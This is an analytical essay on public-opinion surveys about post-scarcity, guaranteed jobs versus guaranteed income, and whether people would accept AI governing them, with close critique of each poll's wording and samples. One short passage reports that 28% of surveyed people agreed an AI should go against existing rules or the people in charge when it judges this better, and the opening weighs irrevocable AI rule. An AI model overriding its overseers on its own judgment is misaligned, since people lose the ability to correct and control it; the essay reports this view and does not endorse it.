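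Voters will sometimes judge wrongly, and status-quo bias or a frightening film might lead them to vote out a good system. With these numbers, permanence gives the better result only if they would vote out a good system more than about 56% of the time. The figures are invented, and a smaller risk of a bad system would make permanence look better. But the example suggests that a supporter of irrevocable rule has to believe either that the AI is very likely to be good or that people are very poor at recognising when it is. The comparison also depends on a vote to remove the system actually removing it, which Sparrow doubts in the case of a superintelligence.

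## Surveys on whether people want a world of plenty without necessary work

Most surveys about a future of plenty leave out who or what would govern it. They cover wealth and the end of necessary work, two of the four components of the invented country, so they come closest to measuring whether people want the prosperity for its own sake. Support is often near half or lower, which is less than one might expect, and the people who ran the surveys offer different reasons for it.

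### How many Americans want post-scarcity

Starting in early 2025, a private individual in the San Francisco Bay Area paid an online polling service to ask Americans unusual questions, apparently a few hundred people at a time. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and their answers were weighted to match the census. One question was whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still live well, while robots did everything that people didn't want to do.

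Only 51% were in favour. The organiser had expected more than 80% and suspected that people had associated the robots with lost jobs. In a second version, the goods therefore appeared by magic, at nobody's expense, but support fell further. In a third version, there was no magic and people still worked, but everyone earned ten times as much as now, after inflation.

| Imagined change | In favour | Opposed | Neither |
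|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to work on anything, a high quality of life, robots do the rest | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| The same freedom, with goods that appear by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Ten times the present income for everyone | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The drop from 51% to 38% is probably too large to be due to chance, even with samples of 200. The income version is also odd because few people opposed it and very many took no side. Some of those who took no side may have reasoned that if everyone were ten times richer, the same number of families would still compete for the same houses near good schools. Among people who took a side, about two thirds were in favour in both the robot and income versions.

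These figures warrant some caution. The polling service's terms forbid customers to publish results under its name, so outsiders cannot check how good its panel is.

In the same series, 66% of Americans said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time, and 14% said they would not, so they aren't simply suspicious of everything that sounds too good. But that question was about a reversible personal choice, while the post-scarcity questions were about changing the world for everybody. People don't necessarily want as a collective project what they want for themselves. When the organiser asked whether greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, 35% said yes and 35% said no.

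Support was also much lower when the question was about the machines. After reading a description of superintelligent AI, 6% thought building it would be a good idea and 75% a bad one. For AI that improves itself, the figures were 12% and 69%. In a much larger survey from early 2026, reported in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 69% of Americans expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful to people, and 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial. So roughly half of Americans like the idea of robots doing the unwanted work, but hardly any want the kind of AI that company leaders expect to make this possible. None of these questions mentioned government by AI, so respondents cannot have been reacting to the loss of a vote unless they assumed that such a system would end up in charge.

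### Whole utopias and their parts

An older survey suggests that people's responses depend a lot on how completely someone describes the better world. Holden Karnofsky reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that he collected descriptions of ideal societies from existing writing and added some of his own. Several hundred people recruited online rated the most appealing ones on a five-point scale, and none averaged as high as 4.

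The highest-scoring description was of a world where people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They are free to buy and sell anything, choose their daily activities and pick their children's education, and technology lets everyone afford whatever they like. A version without the sentences about wealth and happiness still came third, although the other leading descriptions all stressed plenty. A utopia built around government "performed horribly", which Karnofsky had not expected because his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left.

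Single features scored much higher than whole societies. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial and gender discrimination each scored 4.5 or higher. People can like the parts more than the whole without being inconsistent. Suppose a utopia has ten features and each puts off a different tenth of its readers. Each feature then has 90% approval, but every reader dislikes one of them.

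Karnofsky's own explanation is that utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction, humour and even friendship from struggling with things together. They sound homogeneous because a vivid description has to pick a particular way of life, which will appeal to only a small part of the population and looks oppressive when everyone has to follow it. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and they notice that something is missing.

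Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner about an ideal community whose members work four hours a day, choose a new workplace whenever they like and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. He grants that almost every sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement, but he still imagines fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

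The explanation fits the ratings well, but he proposed it after seeing them and did not test it, for example by giving some readers a duller version of the same society. *What if AI development goes well*, an essay on ideal forms of AI governance, takes the results as evidence that people dislike utopias that ignore their differences. That is plausible too, but the winning description also differed from the government-centred one in its politics. Comparing two texts can't show which difference mattered, though a conjoint experiment could.

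Psychologists who studied samples in Australia, China, Britain and the United States found that most people's visions of an ideal society fell into four types: modern and green, primitivist, futurist, and religious. If people's ideals vary in this way, no single picture of abundance is likely to appeal to everyone. Someone with a primitivist ideal, for example, has reason to dislike a world of robots no matter who controls them.

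Karnofsky thinks a utopia can seem less alien if it changes less or lets people choose. Almost nobody would object to a world exactly like ours but without cancer. His more ambitious proposal is a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different society, where people also decide beforehand how and when they can reconsider. The alien quality of a utopia resembles what status-quo bias would produce, and he believes people might come to accept a very different world if they reached it one step at a time. That seems right for changes people can try and abandon, but it has little bearing on a change that has to happen all at once or cannot be undone.

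Two surveys from the years before chatbots were common asked about AI futures more directly. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote a book, *Life 3.0*, with twelve scenarios for life after advanced AI, and Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, invited anyone to choose among them online. At least 14,866 people answered. As Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises them, the scenarios include:

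- an *egalitarian utopia*, with a guaranteed income and no property;
- a *benevolent dictator*, an AI that everybody knows runs society under strict rules, and that most people are glad of;
- a *protector god*, an AI that looks after human happiness and hides so well that people feel in control of their own destiny;
- an *enslaved god*, a superintelligence that humans confine and use to produce enormous wealth.

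The list separates views on plenty from views on AI rule better than most later surveys do, since the first scenario offers material security without an AI in charge and the last puts humans in charge of the AI. But the respondents had sought out the website of a book about superintelligence, and many of them presumably already cared about the subject, so we cannot infer from their choices how many members of the public would welcome a benevolent dictator.

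The other survey used a representative sample of the British population. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had sorted stories about AI into four hopes and four fears. With Kate Coughlan, they asked the public about all eight and published the results in 2019. Only the prospects of an easier life and a longer life produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, worried more people than they excited. Because an easier life was among the more popular prospects, a general dislike of labour-saving machines is a less plausible explanation for the cool response to a life without work.

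### Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income

More recent surveys have often asked the narrower question of whether society should give people other jobs or money if machines take over most work. Both options can provide for everyone, so the answers are less affected by worry about poverty and show more of what people think about work itself.

The widest survey of this kind is the eighth of the Global Dialogues run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that collects public views on AI. It worked with the Windfall Trust on this round. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* presents the answers of 1,041 people in 64 countries, who chose between a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, and a "Guaranteed Income Society", in which work is no longer central. Of these, 52% chose the jobs society and 39% the income society. The remaining 9%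 had no preference, according to Perrigo's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (TIME, April 2026).

Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. In North America they led by 47.2% to 40.8%, a small margin for a regional subsample. Participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 67% of them were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project says the survey is not a nationally representative poll, so 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of humanity that prefers jobs.

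American surveys with much larger samples point in the same direction. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works on Democratic Party messaging, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, published the results in late 2025 in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. He reports that people mostly preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Consistent Democratic voters leaned towards the basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters leaned towards the jobs guarantee. The middle-aged were more evenly split than the young or the old.

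In March 2026 the firm asked 6,594 people how the government should protect Americans from job losses caused by AI. New jobs were the choice of 54%, 17% chose direct income, and 15% wanted no intervention.

The size of the gap depends heavily on whether people have to choose. When pollsters ask about each policy separately, majorities often support both.

| Survey | Format | Jobs programme | Guaranteed or basic income |
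|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, May 2017, US adults | Separate questions | 58% | 60% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026, 64 countries | Choice between two societies | 52% | 39% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026, US | Choice of government priority | 54% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026, US voters | Separate proposals | 74% | 59% |

Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 people. Its jobs question was demanding because it described a federal programme that would pay people for tasks even if machines could do them faster and more cheaply. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked about programmes funded by a tax on AI companies, and that funding source may have made all the programmes more popular. In a Gallup survey published in early 2018, 48% supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI and 52% opposed it. So people who choose jobs over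 income when they must pick one may still be willing to take the income.

The options in a forced choice can also be unequal. Blue Rose Research offered a choice between "good-paying jobs" and money so that people could "meet their basic needs", so anyone who wanted to live well had a reason to pick the jobs, even if they didn't care about work. The Global Dialogue also made the jobs more attractive, by promising shorter hours and better conditions. A fairer test would hold income constant and vary only whether people had to work for it.

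The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has attacked the Blue Rose survey more broadly. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) describes the survey as a search for messages that help Democrats, and objects to a question that sets help for workers against profits for technology companies. The question does assume that one side must lose. ITIF also complains that the firm highlighted the 69% who fear superhuman AI, which ITIF calls a science-fiction hypothetical, while burying a more balanced result in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic.

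The complaint about selective presentation also applies to that more balanced result. Another question on the same Blue Rose slide was about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, and only 18% of answers were optimistic, while 39% were pessimistic and 29% unsure. Few people can have had a single settled level of optimism that both questions measured. As for the complaint about hypotheticals, any question about a world without necessary work has to be hypothetical.

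Wording explains a good part of the variation, but not all of the lack of enthusiasm for a life without work. In 2026, jobs led by 13 to 37 points in each of the three surveys in the table, although their wordings were quite different. The American magazine The Argument found that voters would back a jobs guarantee or a basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear, but when its staff discussed the poll, they warned that people have not thought such a theoretical question through. Answers like these could change a good deal once people have experienced job losses.

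### Work as a source of meaning

Respondents who favour jobs most often say that work provides identity, purpose and company. In the Global Dialogue, participants wrote their reasons and then voted on what others had written. Among the statements in favour of jobs, "Because working is part of my purpose in life" drew 60% agreement, and one about purpose, stability and social connection drew 59%. When people ranked what mattered most for the future, 35% put meaningful work in their top three, compared with 38% for food and water and 43% for healthcare.

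Ramamurti found the same attitude among Americans. They strongly supported the idea that jobs give people dignity and purpose. Even among young people and non-voters, who were keenest on being free to pursue their own interests, fewer than 30% saw that freedom as a good thing, far below the 51% who favoured post-scarcity in the smaller poll. Part of the difference is probably that the Blue Rose respondents had the dignity of work in mind when they answered, whereas the other question reminded people that they could work on anything they liked.

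Open questions partly avoid suggesting answers to respondents. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) draws on an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. Nearly 1,000 of them wrote about what people should do to earn a living and have a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many named other kinds of work, such as caring for people or the skilled trades, and some questioned whether earned income should remain so central. The question itself linked earning a living to having a purpose, so it is not surprising that many answers did too.

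People's preference for guaranteed jobs does not seem to come from attachment to the jobs they have. In the Global Dialogue, 66.8% said their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 26.6% said it met their own definition of a good job. Respondents with precarious finances preferred guaranteed jobs, as others did, but those who were also dissatisfied with their present job split about evenly. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people want to keep what jobs provide at their best. If so, the preference for jobs may be weaker than it looks, because an unpaid role that offered the same companionship and usefulness might satisfy people just as well.

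Those who chose the guaranteed income did not dismiss the need for purpose. The statement that people can do meaningful things "without having to work just to survive" drew 62% agreement. The disagreement is about whether people would still have a sense of purpose if nobody had to work, the question Bostrom raised about shallow redundancy. People's answers depend partly on how they expect others to behave.

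Many of the arguments for jobs were about other people. One participant expected a society without work to bring crime and drug problems, and 59% agreed. Support for such claims varied widely between groups. In Indonesia, 75% of participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness, corruption and decadence, compared with 10% of Buddhist participants. Among those aged 56 to 65, 79% agreed with a similar claim, that many people would just drink, take drugs, eat and sleep. These subgroups must be small in a sample of about a thousand mostly young people, so the exact figures mean little. Unlike wanting a purpose for yourself, wanting your neighbours kept busy is not evidence that you would find a life without work empty.

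The best test of the meaning explanation comes from the three versions of the post-scarcity question. Support was lower when the question offered a tenfold income instead of free time (39% against 51%), even though everyone would keep their jobs. If people held back because they valued work, support should have been higher. Opposition did fall from 25% to 19%, as the explanation predicts, but a difference that small could be chance in samples of this size. Valuing work may therefore explain some of the opposition to post-scarcity, but it cannot explain why so many people were unenthusiastic about a tenfold income.

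### Doubt that the plenty would arrive

People may also say no because they do not believe the premise. Asked whether they would like a world in which everyone is rich, they may instead consider what would really happen if somebody promised them such a world. Some of Weijers's students refused the experience machine for much the same reason.

Many people doubt that the technology is possible. In mid-2025 only 25% of respondents in the Bay Area individual's polls thought that superhuman AI would ever be possible, and 35% did when the poll was repeated about half a year later. But people don't necessarily dislike an idea because they find it improbable. Two thirds of Americans said they would take eternal youth, which is at least as hard to believe in as a world run by robots. Karnofsky's respondents gave very high marks to a world with no violent conflict, though few of them can have expected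 to see one.

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 Americans whether they trust two claims made by leaders in government and the technology industry. Of the respondents, 36% trusted the claim that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, and 56% distrusted it. Only 26% trusted the claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67% did not. Many respondents therefore seem to expect that machines will take the work and to doubt that the wealth will reach them.

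Someone worried about losing out could reasonably say no to post-scarcity while wanting everything in the description. A bookkeeper who reads that robots will do everything people don't want to do may think of her own job, and distrust the promise of a high quality of life as she would an employer's reassurances before redundancies. The magic version of the question should have reassured her, because it took nothing from anyone. Its failure to do so is some evidence against this explanation, although invoking magic also does little to make a promise credible.

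Another variation is hard to interpret for a similar reason. After many people had objected that eternal life would lead to overpopulation and inequality, the polls' organiser told new respondents to assume that both problems were solved. Their answers were almost the same. Either those problems had never been the real objection, or people ignored the assurance. Researchers could tell which by asking respondents afterwards whether they had believed the assurance, and checking whether those who had were more favourable.

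In the Global Dialogue, 59% of financially comfortable participants thought AI's benefits would reach them personally, compared with 40% of those who were struggling. In sub-Saharan Africa, 80% thought the benefits would reach their region, the highest share of any region. If people chose guaranteed jobs mainly because they doubted the benefits would arrive, participants there should have leaned towards a guaranteed income, but they clearly preferred jobs. This is only a rough test, because people can expect good AI tools for schools and clinics without expecting a government to pay everyone an income for life.

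Doubt that AI-made wealth will be shared probably lowers support for any promise of it, especially in the United States. That doubt does much less to explain why people offered two guaranteed futures choose the one with jobs.

### Dependence and ownership

People may also dislike living on what someone else chooses to give them. One participant in the Global Dialogue wanted to be self-reliant and "have my destiny in my own hands", and could not see what they would do with living expenses that came from others. Karnofsky's government-centred utopia did poorly among left-leaning respondents, which suggests the same dislike.

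Yet dependence cannot be the whole reason people prefer guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income, because both make a person equally dependent on the state and a minister could abolish either programme. A person in a guaranteed job does something in return for the money, which may make it feel like her own. In Pew's 2017 survey, 58% of Americans were willing to have the government pay people for work that a machine could do better, so the exchange apparently matters to many people even when nobody needs the result.

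People's attitudes to dependence also depend on who provides the support. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services, such as healthcare, education, transport and housing, and 10% chose cash. But when it asked how a global fund for AI wealth should distribute its resources, 67% wanted cash sent directly to people, and 9% wanted government grants or better public services.

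The organisation suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to run them. Its other figures support this reading. Most respondents (56%) distrusted their government to do what is right, and their most common worries about an AI wealth fund were corruption in distributing the money (48.7%) and government interference (32.2%). But the two questions also differed in scale, and a person might sensibly want a clinic run by her own town and a bank transfer from a distant fund.

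Ownership would make the dependence less one-sided. When Blue Rose Research asked who should own the robots and AI systems in a world without paid work, the most popular answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. An even larger group wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters favoured private ownership somewhat more than other people did, but more of them supported broad sharing than private ownership. An owner's dividend can be the same size as a welfare payment, but owners don't have to ask for it. In terms of the argument about domination, the dividend depends less on another party's will, provided that the owners have some real control over what they own.

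Most participants in the Global Dialogue likewise did not think of AI wealth as charity. Asked why people should share in it, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% saw the money as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% saw it as payment for personal data that companies had used to train AI without consent. Compensation was the most common answer in Europe (41% to 39%) and, by a much wider margin, in the Middle East and North Africa (50%). The reason people give affects what they could accept, because compensation goes to those who have lost something and ends when they recover, whereas a claim based on shared knowledge belongs to everyone and has no obvious end. Respondents did not always want equal treatment. With a limited budget, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need, and 64% would start in the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty there.

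These answers suggest that many people who are unenthusiastic about a guaranteed income might be more favourable to a share that is theirs by right. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by offering some respondents a sum as a benefit and others the same sum as a return on their property. Such an experiment would be cheap, and would show more about how people feel about dependence than another comparison of jobs with income.

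For the fund's early days, 52% of participants preferred to have a small team of experts run it. Once it had reached global scale, 69% preferred a large representative council. But 48% wanted the council's members chosen mainly for their expertise, while 34% wanted them elected and 11% wanted governments to appoint them.

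## Surveys on whether people would let AI govern

Surveys about government by AI usually don't mention prosperity, so they come closer to measuring whether people would accept AI as a ruler. The share in favour ranges from under 4% to just over half. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions, and support can vary almost as widely within a single survey.

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project held its ninth Global Dialogue, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues but leaves the decision to them.

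Of 1,000 people answering in these proportions, about 366 would think AI could decide better than their representatives, and 37 would most like AI to decide. Even if all 37 were among the 366, about 329 people would think AI could decide better than their representatives but still prefer some other arrangement.

Those 329 people's answers are consistent. The item on better decisions is about competence and compares AI only with politicians, so someone who thinks badly of politicians can agree without thinking highly of AI. The item on community decisions is about who should decide, and people may want to do that themselves. Similarly, a woman may believe that an app would choose a better husband for her than her parents would, and still not want it to choose.

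Neither percentage shows how many people would accept an AI government. The 36.6% may include people who would never give an AI any authority. The 3.7% includes only those who like the idea best of all, so it leaves out anyone who would accept an AI government after losing a vote on it. The phrase "community decisions" may also have made participants think of a playground or a bus route rather than interest rates.

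Participants were only slightly more willing to let a person decide on their behalf, with 8.4% choosing that option. Among those who wanted to delegate the decision, about three in ten preferred the AI. Taken literally, these answers would rule out parliaments too. Much of the resistance therefore seems to be to giving up the decision at all, whether to an AI or a person.

Support was higher when the AI had less power or the alternative was more trouble. A third (33.0%) preferred having an AI quickly apply existing rules over holding a longer meeting in person. While 38.0% wanted to use AI to find common ground "whenever it might be useful", only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on that common ground. More people would let an AI represent their arguments (26.6%) than would let it attend a meeting in their place (9.5%).

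The organisation also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. This is the most direct evidence that people oppose AI government for reasons beyond doubts about its competence, though some participants may have ignored the supposition, as some of Weijers's students did with the experience machine. About a third did not rule out AI-made rules, far more than the 3.7% who most wanted an AI to decide for them.

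At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should decide because they are affected and the AI is not. This argument is incomplete, because courts exclude judges who have a personal stake in a case. It is stronger for laws, because a legislator who has to live under a bad law has a reason not to pass it. An AI would lack that reason, so its designers would have to give it another.

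### The "better decisions" question in 2025 and the 58% figure

The Collective Intelligence Project had already asked about better decisions several times in 2025, with very similar results. Its *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports 38% agreement across the March (986 people), May (1,058) and August (1,032) rounds combined. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* also reports 38% for the August round alone and notes that the finding has held steady.

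The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the same series differently, reporting that slightly more people agreed each round. With about 1,000 people per round, a rise of a point or two is indistinguishable from chance, and the 2026 figure of 36.6% does not continue the rise. The same page claims that "the global public" consistently considered AI the better decision-maker, although more than 60% of participants did not agree.

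A much higher figure also circulates, though it may be wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the organisation's work in 2025, reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives.

The 58% almost certainly belongs to a different question. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports it as the share who trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and gives 37% for the question on better decisions. Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* also reports 58% for trust. The figure probably comes from the fourth round, in May 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in that round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% trusted elected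 officials to do so, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions than government representatives. The year-end review appears to have combined the number from the trust question with the wording of the question on decisions.

The 58% who trust their chatbot and the 28% who trust elected officials come from separate ratings, so these figures don't show how many people trust their chatbot more than elected officials. At least 30% must trust the chatbot without trusting the officials. The share who rate the chatbot higher could be well above that, but finding it requires comparing each person's two answers.

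Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls comparing chatbots with elected officials "a bit of an apples-to-oranges comparison". A chatbot that helps someone write a letter to her landlord can take her side completely. Her representative also has to consider the landlord, as would an AI that governed them both. People may therefore trust an AI less once it has to divide a budget.

Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that 56.6% trusted AI chatbots but 34.6% trusted AI companies. Somebody would have to build and maintain an AI government, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how people would receive one.

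A more relevant result from the year-end review is that 28% of participants agreed, at least in the abstract, that an AI should go against existing rules or the people in charge when it works out that this would lead to a better result. The review's apparent mistake over the 58% is a reason to treat this figure with caution too.

### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

In a January 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, a quarter of respondents preferred AI to politicians for important decisions about running their country. Bischof's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that the survey covered 2,500 adults in seven countries, but the university's announcement, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, refers to eight. Yet 70% of the sample also thought that unchecked innovation could do society more harm than good.

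Two years later 51% were in favour, but the proposal had changed. In *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), IE University asked people how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI algorithm with access to respondents' data "to maximise your interests". In Europe, 16% were strongly in favour and 35% somewhat in favour.

The university announced the result under the title *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The title overstates the result, because the question was about reducing the number of members, not abolishing them. If the algorithm held 50 of 300 seats, the human members could outvote it, so the arrangement would be closer to AI decisions that people can overrule than to permanent rule by AI.

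The proposal also combined two changes, and some people may have wanted only fewer politicians. In September 2020, about 70% of voters in an Italian referendum approved a large cut in the size of parliament that had nothing to do with AI. Some of the 59% of Italians who supported the algorithm may also have been supporting a smaller parliament. The question had no "I don't know" option, although several others in the survey did.

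| Country | In favour of giving some seats to an algorithm |
|---|---|
| China | 75% |
| Spain | 66% |
| Italy | 59% |
| Estonia | 56% |
| United States | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 31% |

These figures are imprecise because the national samples were small. The survey had 2,769 respondents in 11 countries, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021), or about 250 per country on average. Even a random sample of that size has a sampling error of roughly six points either way. The gap between Spain and the United Kingdom is much too large to be chance, but chance could explain the order of Italy and Estonia.

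The increase from a quarter to a half is not evidence that Europeans became more supportive of AI government between 2019 and 2021. The later survey included Estonia, Poland and Sweden, which were not on Bischof's list of seven countries. More importantly, respondents in 2019 could express support only by preferring AI to politicians, whereas those in 2021 could support the algorithm and keep most of their politicians.

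### American voters under 40

The most far-reaching proposal in these surveys appears in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), which gives the results of a poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from 31 October to 2 November 2025. The poll asked whether, if AI continues to improve, respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". The question began with the statements that advances in AI have led some to suggest a more influential role for it, and that many Americans "are unhappy with the effectiveness of" government officials, agencies and politicians.

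In total, 41% supported the proposal (20% strongly and 21% somewhat), 49% opposed it, and 10% were not sure. Opponents felt more strongly, with 34% of all respondents strongly against.

The Heartland Institute, which The Washington Times (2025) describes as a free-market organisation, sponsored the poll. The results page also names StoppingSocialism.com as a partner. Heartland treats the result as a warning. Its spokesman, Donald Kendal, called it "stunning" in Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* and saw an "AI strong man mentality" in it. He had told Rasmussen Reports about six months earlier, when commenting on another poll for the same sponsor, that AI "must serve people, not rule over them".

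The remark about unhappy Americans probably increased support, which benefits an organisation that wants to alarm people about AI rule. But the proposal to "take power away" from lawmakers probably reduced support, because it sounds like a seizure of power. A pollster who wanted the highest possible figure could have asked about helping parliament to decide. Without a second version of the question, nobody can tell how large either effect was.

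In the same poll, 36% supported revising the Constitution so that an AI could determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religion and property. Thirty-five percent supported letting an AI control all of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war.

Support was only five points lower for the proposal on rights than for the one on policy, which is odd because letting an AI decide who may speak or worship seems a much larger step than letting it set farm subsidies. In the ninth Global Dialogue, by contrast, people's answers varied a great deal with how much power the AI would have. Some of the American respondents may have been expressing a general feeling about AI and government, or agreeing with whatever proposal they saw, without considering each one separately. The 41% is therefore weak evidence that two in five young voters would vote for such a law.

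### Distrust of politicians

People who ran or sponsored these surveys have mostly attributed support for AI to disillusionment with politics. Bischof reports that Diego Rubio of IE University linked the 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. According to Sharecast, Rubio's colleague Oscar Jonsson told CNBC after the 2021 survey that belief in democracy had been declining for decades. Kendal thinks many young Americans consider their institutions so broken and corrupt that putting AI in charge could hardly make things worse.

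Some comparisons between countries fit this explanation. Majorities in Germany and the Netherlands opposed the algorithm in parliament. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a later survey of 25 countries, found that about two thirds or more of adults in each of these two countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. But two countries are not much evidence, and a person can trust her government to regulate AI while disliking most of its other work.

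Other results are harder to explain by distrust. In a Heartland Institute (2025) poll, 55% of self-identified conservatives supported giving AI control of most policy decisions, compared with 41% of all respondents. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time, so if anger at the people in power were the main motive, conservatives should have been less supportive than everyone else. Distrust could still explain the result if many conservatives distrust officials and agencies, both of which the question mentioned, no matter who wins elections. A poll that also measured trust in politicians could help settle this by showing whether the people with the least trust are the ones who want AI to govern.

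Distrust can also have different causes, and AI would address only some of them. When IE University asked in 2021 what would most improve people's belief in democracy, Europeans ranked ending corruption first and electing a strong leader last. An AI that takes no bribes might appeal to someone worried about corruption. The low ranking of a strong leader also suggests that Europeans who want AI in parliament don't necessarily want it to rule as a strongman.

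People who distrust politicians because they never listen have less reason to want an AI government, since an AI that decided everything would leave them with even less of a voice. Tech and Social Cohesion cites an OECD survey in which 69% of people who felt they had a voice in government actions reported high or moderately high trust, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none.

In the ninth Global Dialogue, almost half of participants (48.7%) said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. Yet 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household. People often overstate what they would do, so actual participation would probably rise by much less, but the answer suggests that many want more influence rather than to give up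 on politics and let an AI decide.

Distrust therefore better explains why people agree that AI could outperform politicians than why they might want AI to govern them. People who distrust current decision-makers may want an AI, better politicians or more power for themselves. Survey experiments on perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, are better suited to separating these responses.

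### The human alternative and the wording

People's willingness to let AI take over depends a good deal on whom it would replace. In IE University's 2021 survey, 51% of Europeans would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but only about a third preferred AI to a human for decisions on their welfare payments or a work visa, and a quarter preferred it for a mortgage. Support was this low even though the introduction to these questions mentioned that AI is often more accurate than humans. Given a choice between a robot and a person, only 15% wanted the robot to drive them home and 8% wanted it to carry out a medical test.

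Respondents were more open to AI in the role with higher stakes, since a parliament affects far more lives than a taxi does. One possible reason is that they probably thought well of doctors and poorly of politicians. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, participants in the 2025 Global Dialogues trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than AI chatbots, and they trusted elected representatives and civil servants less. Personal risk may also matter, since a bad taxi ride can injure the passenger but a bad law in a hypothetical parliament doesn't harm the person answering the survey.

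People also preferred AI to unpopular humans when the AI would only help. For decisions on spending local taxes, 47.8% of participants in the ninth Global Dialogue wanted help from AI and 28.0% wanted it from a human. For rules on online content, the figures were 40.9% and 22.2%. So a general dislike of machines in public life can't explain why so few wanted an AI to make the decision.

| Survey | What people responded to | In favour of AI |
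|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019, Europe | AI or politicians for important national decisions | 25% |
| IE University, 2021, Europe | Fewer members of parliament, with their seats going to an algorithm | 51% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025, many countries | AI could make better decisions than representatives | 37–38% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025, US voters under 40 | AI control of most public policy decisions | 41% |
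| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026, 69 countries | AI could make better decisions than representatives | 36.6% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026, 69 countries | Preferred way to handle community decisions | 3.7% |

Only the last question in the table gave people the option of using AI while deciding for themselves, and half chose it. The American question let people support a transfer of power, oppose it or say they were not sure, but it had no option for those who wanted AI to improve government without taking it over. Some of the 41% would probably have chosen a more modest role for AI if the pollster had offered one. A vignette experiment could measure how many by offering only half the sample an extra option in which AI advises and elected lawmakers decide.

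None of the proposals in the table mentioned higher incomes or better health as a result of AI government, or explained whether people could later remove the AI. A respondent who assumes that the next election could reverse the change is answering a different question from one who assumes it is permanent. The surveys measure opinions of AI government separately from the appeal of prosperity, but they don't show how much a large gain in wealth or the right to remove the AI would change those opinions.

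### What young and online samples can't show

Younger people tend to be more favourable to AI in government. In the 2021 survey, over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the algorithm in parliament, while most people over 55 opposed it. In the American sample, which was limited to under-40s, 40% of those aged 18 to 24 supported AI control of the largest militaries, compared with 30% of those aged 35 to 39. More of the men (46%) than the women (37%) supported giving AI control of most policy decisions.

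The American poll is weak evidence of what the whole electorate thinks, because the electorate is much older than the people polled. It also can't show whether support will grow as older voters die. Today's 20-year-olds may keep their views, or they may become more cautious once they own houses and depend on pensions that an AI could change. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same generation repeatedly over several decades.

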